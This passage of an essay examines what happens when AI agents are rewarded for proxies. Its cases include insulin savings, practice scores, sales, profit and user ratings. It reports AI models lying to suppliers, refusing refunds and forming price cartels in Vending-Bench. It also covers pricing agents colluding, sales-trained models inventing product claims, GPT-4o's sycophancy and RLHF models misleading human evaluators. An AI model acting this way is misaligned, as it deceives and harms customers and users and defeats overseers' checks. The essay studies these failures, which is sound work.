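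The "true" goal in this experiment was to keep the patient's expected costs down, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Agents with larger neural networks reduced the risk further, but they used more insulin and the total bill went up. An emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so the larger agents were using more than 4,200 extra units for each extra visit they prevented. The harm was purely financial, and many patients would gladly accept it, but Pan and colleagues have in mind a patient who can't afford the higher bill.

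Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reversed the roles, with far worse results. Their reward prioritised saving money on insulin, while the true goal was a low health risk. Under their base policy, which imitated a standard insulin controller, the reward and the patient's health rose and fell together, so the reward looked like a reasonable proxy. But an agent that maximised the savings had a health-risk score of 599 thousand, about eight times as high as the base policy's 72.6 thousand.

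Laidlaw and colleagues show that giving slightly less insulin at each decision can take glucose far outside the healthy range, because the small differences accumulate. When they penalised the agent for choosing different doses from the base policy, it avoided this outcome but did no better than the base policy. When they penalised it for reaching combinations of glucose level and dose that were rare under the base policy, the risk score fell to 47.6 thousand, close to the 43.4 thousand of an agent trained on health risk itself.

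### Survival as a reward

As a reward, survival leaves out much less of what matters to patients than savings on insulin do. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, kills many patients in intensive care, and doctors must keep deciding how much intravenous fluid to give and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, which learned a dosing policy from hospital records, with a reward for each patient who survived and a penalty for each who died. On average it recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors had given. In a 2019 follow-up, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues present the system as a demonstration that reinforcement learning can produce useful treatment recommendations from hospital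 records.

The main evidence for the policy was that patients died least often when their doctors' doses happened to be close to the AI's. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar pattern for a later system. But this pattern can appear even if the doses make no difference. Suppose 1,000 mild cases have a 5% death rate and 1,000 severe cases have a 30% death rate, whatever the treatment. If doctors' doses match the AI's in 80% of mild cases and 20% of severe ones, then 10% of the matched patients die, compared with 25% of the others. The policy would then appear to save lives because most of the matched patients had mild cases.

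Researchers adjust for how ill the patients were, but only as far as the records describe it. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to AI advice on sepsis, cites an estimate that systems like the AI Clinician could cut mortality from about 13% to about 5%. It also calls the effect of treatment on an individual patient "largely unknowable", because sepsis is physiologically complex. The true outcome of the AI Clinician's policy is unknown from these records, because the policy didn't choose the treatment for any of the patients in them. An agent can hardly fake survival, but it gets only one result per patient, after dozens of decisions, and most of what determines that result is outside its control.

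### Practice scores and unaided tests

Education offers a cleaner comparison between a quick signal and a slow one. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in high school mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms at one large school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Some students practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI. All of them later took a test on the same material without help.

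Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on the test (KQED, *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*). Students with the tutoring version solved 127% more practice problems than those without AI, but did no better on the test. Bastani and colleagues think students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch", getting answers from it instead of practicing.

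Neither chatbot had learned from these students' practice scores, so the trial isn't a case of reward hacking, but it shows what an agent rewarded for practice scores would gain by handing out answers. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the practice score is hackable, because students with the ordinary chatbot scored higher than students working alone in practice but lower on the test. A designer could easily miss this without a group that had no AI, because students with the tutoring chatbot did better than those with the ordinary one on both practice and the test.

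### Teachers who changed the answers

Rewarding a tutor for unaided exam results would close that loophole, since the tutor can't sit the exam. But exam results can be manipulated in other ways, and some teachers have done so. Jacob and Levitt (*Rotten Apples*, 2002) looked for signs that staff in Chicago's public schools had altered pupils' answer sheets. Test scores had become important to teachers across the US. In California, for example, a teacher could receive up to $25,000 for a large rise in scores (*Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, NBER).

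Jacob and Levitt's method looked for two clues together: an unexpected swing in a class's scores and a suspicious pattern of answers. A real gain in knowledge should mostly last into the next year, while a gain from altered answer sheets should not. As for the answers, if pupils have a 30% chance of getting each of six hard questions right, the chance that a given pupil gets all six is about 0.07%. When several pupils in one class do so, someone may have filled in the same block of answers on each sheet. Either clue could have an innocent explanation, such as a lesson that happened to cover those six questions, but it is much harder to find one for both.

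"Rotten Apples", Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt's study of teacher cheating in Chicago, estimates that serious cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary school classrooms each year. The true figure could be higher because the method detects altered answers but not subtler cheating. The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, later reported that six teachers were fired and three principals reprimanded as a result of the findings.

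Cheating also responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. Jacob and Levitt warn especially about rules with a sharp cut-off, where altering a few answers near the line can decide the outcome. "Pass the Spanish exam" has such a cut-off, so a tutor rewarded for a pass would have more reason to cheat for a borderline student than one rewarded for each extra mark.

Most classrooms showed no sign of cheating, although their teachers faced similar incentives. Teachers have consciences and could lose their careers, and many presumably never considered cheating. A reward-maximising agent has such restraints only if its designers build them in or it learns them in training. However, a school can easily keep an AI tutor away from the answer sheets, which it can't always do with its teachers.

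### Delay, faking and unmeasured goals

| Reward | When it arrives | How it could rise without the benefit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps after a suggestion | Half an hour | Hand movements, or a walk moved from later in the day | Fitness, the user's patience |
| Savings on insulin | With each dose | Too little insulin | Health |
| Survival of sepsis | Days to months | Almost no way | How well the patient recovers |
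| Practice score | Minutes | Giving away answers | What the student can do alone |
| Unaided exam | Weeks to months | Altered answer sheets | Skills the exam doesn't test |

A delayed reward is harder to learn from but often captures more of an action's consequences. HeartSteps makes up to 450 decisions per user in 90 days and gets a step count soon after most of them, while a tutor might get one exam result a term. But many consequences take longer than half an hour to appear, so a quick reward usually misses them. Some rewards are also easy to fake, but that is a separate problem from leaving things out. The savings on insulin were real, yet they were the worst of the five rewards because they left out nearly everything that matters to a patient.

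The range of actions an agent can take matters as much as the reward signal. Step counts worked fairly well as a reward partly because HeartSteps had few ways to influence them. It only chose whether to send a suggestion, and its designers had decided what kinds of suggestions it could send. An assistant that writes its own messages can try thousands of approaches, and Williams and colleagues' chatbots found harmful ones within a few rounds of training.

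A designer who needs a quick reward can still check it against a slower measurement. For example, a tutor could learn from practice scores while the school occasionally tested students without the tutor's help and compared their results with those of a group that had no tutor. Some students would have to go without the tutor, and the results would take weeks. The school would also have to avoid rewarding the tutor for the test results, or the test would become another target and need its own check.

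## What happens when sales or profit are the reward?

A shop seldom learns whether its products helped its customers, whereas a school can check an AI tutor by testing students without its help. The case for rewarding an agent for sales or profit, as Silver and Sutton suggest, is that people don't usually spend their own money on things they expect to be useless.

### What a purchase reveals

Suppose a customer expects a phone case to be worth $\hat{v}$ to them, and it turns out to be worth $v$. They buy it at price $p$ if $\hat{v} > p$, but they are better off only if $v > p$. A seller can win the sale by improving the case or cutting the price, but also by raising the customer's expectations, which does not benefit the customer.

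People's expectations of a product are most accurate when they know it and buy it often. Someone who has bought the same coffee every Monday for a year knows how it tastes, so next Monday's sale is good evidence that it is worth the money to them. A couple disappointed by their wedding photographer learn just as much, but they are unlikely to hire another one. Some qualities stay hidden even after years of use. A person who takes a vitamin every morning may never find out whether it does anything, so their repeat purchases are weak evidence of its value. Lock-in also weakens the evidence, because a customer may renew a photo-storage subscription mainly to avoid the chore of moving 20,000 pictures.

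Repeat business can make honesty more profitable than exaggeration. Suppose an honest pitch wins 50 customers out of 100 and an exaggerated one wins 56, but 20 of those 56 feel cheated and never return. If every other buyer comes back $k$ times, the honest pitch brings in $50 + 50k$ sales and the exaggerated one $56 + 36k$. The honest pitch sells more once $k$ exceeds 0.43, so a single repeat purchase is enough, provided the agent's horizon includes it. If customers can't detect the exaggeration, or can't leave, the exaggerated pitch sells more at any horizon.

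Profit also depends on the price, so it can rise while customers benefit less, even if they are well informed. If a coffee is worth $5 to a regular customer and its price goes up from $3 to $4.50, the customer will keep buying it. Each sale is still good evidence that the customer benefits, but the benefit has shrunk from $2 to 50 cents and the seller has gained the difference.

### Pitches trained on simulated customers

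El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over customers, voters and social-media readers. For the sales task, the model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 electronic products sold on Amazon. Twenty simulated customers, each played by GPT-4o-mini with a different life story, read both pitches, wrote down their thoughts and picked one. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the pitch most customers chose. A second training method also taught the model to predict the customers' thoughts. The other two tasks worked the same way but used biographies of political candidates and news articles.

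The table gives results for the second method. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%.

| Market | Model | Gain (percentage points) | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9%, 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7%, 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1%, 6.4% |
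| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7%, 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8%, 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric also rose by two to three points in the election messages, and slightly more of the social-media posts encouraged unsafe behaviour. This happened even though the models were told to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone" when the product description did not mention silicone. The simulated customers saw only the pitch, so they could not penalize the model for inventing this detail.

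The paper's best-known figures are a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, but they come from two different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3%, the larger of the two sales gains, increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. Total sales also could not change, because every customer had to choose one of two pitches for the same product, so a gain in sales only meant that more customers chose one pitch over the other.

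There is little sign that deception drove the gains in the sales task. Llama made about three more false pitches among 1,024, far too few to explain a six-point gain. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's false claims rose by more than half while its win rate stayed almost exactly at 50%. Some of the rise may be a side effect of extra training. A comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen pitches could have tested this. The social-media results for Qwen are more worrying, because false claims nearly tripled alongside the largest gain.

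The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the life stories with demographic profiles, the gains in win rate persisted and misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. With real people, the Llama model trained by the second method won 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to its result with simulated customers. This is good evidence that the persuasion carries over to real people. But these participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and they never received a product that might have disappointed them. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications.

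Training the model to predict customers' thoughts hardly helped it sell. In direct contests between the two methods, this training added 0.2 points in sales and 1.6 on social media. Each pitch went to all 20 customers, so knowing what each one thought was little help.

### Prices learned from profit alone

Pricing algorithms can harm customers without writing them a word. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two competing sellers, each run by a simple reinforcement learning algorithm whose reward was its own profit. In every period, each algorithm picks one of 15 prices, knowing only the two prices from the period before. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,p)$ of the long-run profit from charging price $p$ after the pair of prices $s$, which makes 3,375 numbers in all, and updates one of them per period:

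$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \gamma \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the new pair of prices, $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95. The algorithms start by choosing at random and experiment less over time.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

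where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm after learning, $\pi^N$ is the profit under ordinary competition and $\pi^M$ is the profit if the two firms acted as one monopolist. The gain was between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast the algorithms learned and how much they experimented.

In this market a unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is about 1.47, and 94% of customers buy at that price. At a gain of 85%, both sellers charge about 1.77 and 84% of customers buy. Each firm then earns 44% more than at the competitive price, while the remaining customers pay more for the same product. A reward for units sold would have discouraged the higher price, because it reduces sales.

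The algorithms keep prices high by punishing each other for undercutting. If one seller cuts its price, the other responds with low prices for a while, and then both gradually return to the high price. Versions that couldn't remember past prices couldn't punish, and they priced almost competitively. Short-sighted versions did too, with a gain of only 16% at $\gamma = 0.35$. The long horizon that makes honesty profitable with returning customers therefore also makes it profitable to keep prices high. Adding a third or fourth seller reduced the gain, but substantial collusion remained.

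None of the 3,375 numbers describes what a customer believes or wants. Customers affect the numbers only through the profit each price brings in, so the numbers contain at most the first of the four levels of person model, average responses. An agent can therefore harm people without a model of their minds. Kumar and Garrabrant consider keeping such models out of an agent, but that would not have lowered these prices.

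The main reason to doubt that this happens in real markets is that the algorithms learn slowly. In a typical setting they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take 97 years at one price an hour. Language models don't have this problem because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two of them set prices in the same kind of market and told each to maximise its firm's long-term profit. They did not tell the agents the demand curve or that their rival was a computer, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. The agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues found the same with GPT-5.2.

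Small changes in the instructions had a large effect. When the instructions repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price could increase the quantity sold, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. The researchers also rewound some simulations and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and the agent then charged substantially more. This is stronger evidence than the agent's written reasoning alone, because it shows that reasoning about price wars changed the price.

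### Agents told to make money

Fish and colleagues instructed their agents to pursue profit but didn't train them on it. The best-known AI shopkeepers were also instructed this way, not trained on profit. A lie that earns one of these agents money doesn't change its weights or make it more likely to lie in its next run. Such tests show how a model trained for other purposes behaves when someone tells it that only money counts. Training on profit could make its conduct better or worse.

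Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, published *Vending-Bench* (2025) to test whether agents could stay coherent over a long task, and the agents' performance often deteriorated. The current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model is told that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and answers customers who demand refunds. In a competitive version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email and trade with each other.

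Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports these results from September. The balances are averages for models playing alone, but some of the conduct was observed in the Arena.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
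| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about thirty times |

The most profitable model was honest, so high profit in this simulation does not require lying. Among Anthropic's models, however, the better-behaved ones have tended to earn less. Opus 5.5 stayed out of cartels and made less than Opus 5. Andon Labs' earlier post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors but performed worse. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that honesty lowered their earnings.

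Single episodes are better evidence that lying can increase profit. Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda when it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for but not received. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, which rules out ordinary mistakes.

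Customers and rivals also fared badly in an Arena contest in July. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six games. In one game, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails had no clear penalty. It also broke 11 truces with competitors. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that all the machines charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026).

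*AutoVend* (2026) surveys related tests and finds that they judge sellers mainly by the money they accumulate. Ranking models this way doesn't distinguish one that negotiates well from one that invents quotes. Some of the pressure also comes from the instructions. In the Arena test of Claude Mythos Preview, described on the page *Andon Labs*, the instructions included a threat to shut down agents that made less profit.

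Real customers have been much harder to exploit. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instruction to "generate profits" from popular products. Employees could message the agent on Slack, and they talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value. The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent. The shop became profitable in a second phase, with newer models and better tools, though The Decoder reports that the agent was still too friendly and open to manipulation. These customers were colleagues who enjoyed testing the agent, so the experiment doesn't show how ordinary shoppers would behave. Commercial success outside the office isn't assured either. In September 2026, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* relayed a report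 of a shop that had no customers and was losing money fast.

### Individual customers and total demand

Most of the profitable behavior in these cases didn't require predictions about individual customers. The pricing algorithms needed only the profit that followed each pair of prices. Vending-Bench's simulated sales depend on things like the price, the season and the weather, so a demand curve is enough. Refusing every refund takes even less knowledge, because the agent doesn't have to distinguish between complaints. El and Zou's models had to learn which words appeal to an audience, but they used the same pitch for all 20 customers.

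When the agent negotiated, its success depended on the individual supplier. An invented quote works only if the supplier believes it and would rather cut its price than lose the order, so the agent needs some idea of what the supplier knows to choose a plausible figure. Project Vend's agent had to deal with customers one at a time, and it lost money partly because it did not anticipate what they were trying to get from it. None of these experiments trained an agent on profit while also letting it treat each customer differently, as the online shop with the pushy message could.

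### Competition, refunds and the law

Markets and courts may already correct a reward based on sales or profit. Competitors win customers from an overpriced seller, refunds cancel bad sales, and courts punish fraud. If all three worked perfectly, an agent could hardly profit from harming its customers.

Competition lowered prices in one of these cases, when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated its rivals by breaking the $2.15 agreement and gave customers a slightly cheaper drink. But the sellers in Calvano and colleagues' simulations were competitors too, and they learned to keep prices high because each could see and punish the other's price cuts. Competition is also a poor check on claims that customers can't verify. If describing watch cases as "silicone" sells more of them, a seller who does so falsely can take customers from an honest one.

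Purchases may become even weaker evidence when software does the shopping. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping agents, at consumers' expense. A sale to such an agent shows what led the agent to buy, and the agent's owner may not look closely at what arrives.

Refunds can close the gap between $\hat{v}$ and $v$, because the seller makes no profit from a disappointed customer who gets the money back. In Vending-Bench, however, the agent that earns the profit also decides whether to pay refunds, so Opus 5 had an incentive to refuse them, and it did. Paying them would not have ruined it, since GPT-5.6 Sol paid out $655 in the same contest and still won. That is about $109 a game, against a final balance that TechFeed puts at roughly $7,400. A card company or marketplace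 that could order refunds would take the decision away from the agent, but no refund policy helps a buyer who never discovers that the case isn't silicone.

Some of those false claims may be illegal. El and Zou note that the invented silicone could count as deceptive under Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act. But to an agent rewarded only for profit, a fine is just another cost. If a false claim earns $10,000 and regulators catch one such claim in 50, the fine has to exceed $500,000 before false claims lose money on average. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later moved toward similar schemes anyway.

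Antitrust policy typically targets explicit agreements, so firms are harder to prosecute when their algorithms raise prices without one. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, warning companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance". Yet an investigator who examined the researchers' pricing agents would find no messages between the two firms and no instruction to collude, only an instruction to maximise long-term profit.

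## What happens when users' ratings are the reward?

A chatbot's user can give a thumbs-up before acting on the answer, and unlike a purchase, it costs no money. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the new version within days because the model's answers had become too flattering.

### The GPT-4o update

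The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and popularity with users. The April update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

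A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up a share $w$ of the total reward, the two replies earn

$$R_{\text{candid}} = 0.8 - 0.3w, \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.6 + 0.3w.$$

Candour earns more reward than flattery only while $w$ is below one third. Raising $w$ from 30% to 40% would therefore switch training from favouring candour to favouring flattery, though a designer might expect only a slightly friendlier model.

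OpenAI found that the new GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. It is uncertain how much of this came from the ratings. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It also saw cases where memory made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. The simulated experiments by Williams and colleagues are clearer evidence that ratings can cause this kind of behaviour. The GPT-4o episode shows that a leading developer released such a model to the public, even though it had already discussed the risk internally.

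### Why the release went ahead

OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It chose to rely on the positive results over the testers' impressions, which it later described as "the wrong call".

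The A/B test was a weak check. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how much they use the model. Training had just rewarded the model for good ratings, so it was likely to do well in the test whether or not its answers had improved. The testers' impressions deserved more weight than their number suggested, because nobody had trained the model to please them.

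OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI had monitored user feedback, among other things, over the weekend, so users' reactions may have helped to expose the problem as well as cause it.

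### What OpenAI changed

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In the later account, it said it would also test for sycophancy before each release and let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B results were good.

OpenAI also changed the reward for GPT-5, released that August. It scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a training signal, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The system card doesn't specify whether the same kind of grader produced both the reward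 and the test results. If so, the improvement would partly reflect the model learning to satisfy the grader.

Sycophancy scores and many thumbs-up ratings are prejudgements in Silver and Sutton's sense, so OpenAI was using one kind of prejudgement to restrain another. It also continued to learn from users. OpenAI trained GPT-5's router, which selects the model that answers a question, on signals such as when users switched models and which responses they preferred, along with measured correctness.

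In October 2025, OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut inadequate responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. The company also began testing for emotional reliance on the model, which a satisfied user would probably not report as a fault.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out, then restored it after complaints from paying subscribers, some of whom told the company that they preferred it (OpenAI (2026)). It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Some of those users had become attached to its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Their attachment shows that a company can't assume users will welcome a less agreeable model. It doesn't show that they wanted extreme flattery, because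 OpenAI had already withdrawn the extremely flattering version in April 2025.

### Why flattery gets good ratings

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how flattery affects the people who receive it. They first asked 11 language models for advice on personal problems. The questions included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in all 2,000 cases, but the models on average found the poster not at fault 51% of the time.

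The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a response that either took their side or agreed with the readers' verdict. In the other, participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

| Effect of the sycophantic AI, compared with the other | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
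|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the response | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. The 9% difference in rated quality is modest, but its effect on training accumulates over many updates.

It is less certain whether flattery left these people worse off. For the imagined conflicts, the forum's readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, so participants who became more convinced they were right were probably mistaken. Nobody independently judged the participants' own conflicts, which the researchers had chosen to be ambiguous, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions rather than their actions. Still, the ratings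 went up in both experiments without any sign that the advice was better, which makes them a poor reward for this kind of advice.

### Wrong answers that look right

Flattery works on questions where the user has a stake in the answer, but ratings can also fail on plain questions of fact. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports this failure in two small language models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. The researchers trained both by reinforcement learning and asked people to judge the outputs from before and after training.

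The researchers tried two rewards for the question-answering model. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem, because a pilot study had found that human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. This reward agreed with people's judgements almost as well as people agreed with each other.

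| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' outputs more often, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. When the reward was based on judgements of arguments, the evaluators did worse than chance. Laziness doesn't explain their errors, since they earned a bonus for correct decisions, and those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

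The trained question-answering model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so evaluators relied on tests, and some of its incorrect programs passed every test they wrote. No one had designed the rewards to encourage deception. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less when they were wrong, which suggests that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

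The evaluators had three minutes for each question about a passage that would take most people about fifteen minutes to read, and ten minutes for each program. With more time, they would probably have caught more errors. But a chatbot's users are often in a hurry too, and many ask a question because they can't check the answer.

### Ratings in real conversations

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have since looked for the same conflict among actual users. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude by whether they might weaken the user's judgement. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief in an elaborate conspiracy. In others, it gave a verdict on whether someone's partner was abusive, or wrote romantic messages that the user seemed to send word for word. Even the most common severe problem,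 a risk of false beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

The team applied the same classification to over 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Interactions classified as having a moderate or severe risk received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. This held for false beliefs and for value judgements and personal decisions left to Claude.

Ratings looked different when the conversation contained signs that the harm had happened. Users who had acted on Claude's words against their own values gave far fewer thumbs-up than average. Some had sent a message Claude drafted, then came back to complain that "it wasn't me". Users who had adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory, gave more thumbs-up than average. Part of this contrast comes from the method, which often identified regretted actions by the user's expressions of regret. The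 contrast is still consistent with ratings falling when users notice the harm. Waiting for the consequences before asking for a rating would help users who regret sending a message, but not those who still hold a false belief.

These comparisons can't show that the risky replies caused the good ratings. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. So Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, also called a reward model. They wrote 360 prompts that invited risky replies, sampled up to 32 responses to each and kept the one the preference model scored highest. Choosing from more responses didn't change the share of risky replies much. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may have cancelled the bias in users' raw ratings but didn't make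 risky replies much less common.

### Clicks, watch time and surveys

Companies that recommend videos and posts have been optimising human reactions for much longer than chatbot developers, and have changed which reaction they measure several times. YouTube at first relied heavily on clicks, which reward misleading titles and thumbnails as well as good videos. In 2012 it moved to watch time, but people will also sit through a poor video to see a promised ending. A YouTube director described the problem to PPC Land: "We don't want to just assume that all time is valuable".

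YouTube told Fortune (2019) that it had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured with viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. YouTube now says its recommendation system's two goals are to help people find videos they want to watch and to satisfy viewers over the long term. Each change moved the measure closer to what viewers would endorse, but no measure was good enough to use alone.

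Facebook made a similar change. In January 2026, Meta (2026) announced that its short-video service, Reels, had moved beyond likes and watch time to a model trained on survey answers. PPC Land (2026) reported that Reels asks randomly selected users "How well does this video match your interests?" and that they answer on a five-point scale. According to Social Media Today, the system had matched users' true interests only 48.3% of the time before the surveys. Meta found that the new model increased satisfaction, engagement and the number of users who came back.

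So a company can use better feedback without losing its audience. However, the survey still measures how well a video matches someone's interests, and a video can match them perfectly when the person would rather be asleep. A model that predicts survey answers is also a proxy for those answers, with the same risk of over-optimisation as the reward models that Gao and colleagues studied.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with what users said they wanted. The researchers audited Twitter's ranking algorithm, which favoured posts likely to get a reaction, against a feed that put the newest posts first. The algorithm showed users more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users did not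 prefer the political posts the algorithm picked.

When Milli and colleagues instead ranked posts by users' stated preferences, anger, partisanship and hostility all decreased. But the new ranking may also have favoured posts that agreed with users' existing views, a milder version of the problem with chatbots. Asking people for their opinion corrects for what they click on in anger, but they still like being told that they are right.

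### Learning from complaints

The case for learning from users is strongest when they explain what went wrong. OpenAI notes in its account of the GPT-4o episode that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A written complaint is more informative, and it often includes details only the user knows, such as that they wanted a shorter answer or had already tried the suggested fix.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents learning from such messages as a core part of Silver and Sutton's programme. The researchers, most of them at Meta, analysed over a million conversations between ChatGPT and its users. In 26.5% of their messages, users asked again with some feedback, such as a request for more detail. Only 1.25% of messages expressed praise or satisfaction, so developers who want to learn from ordinary conversation have far more criticism than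 praise to work with.

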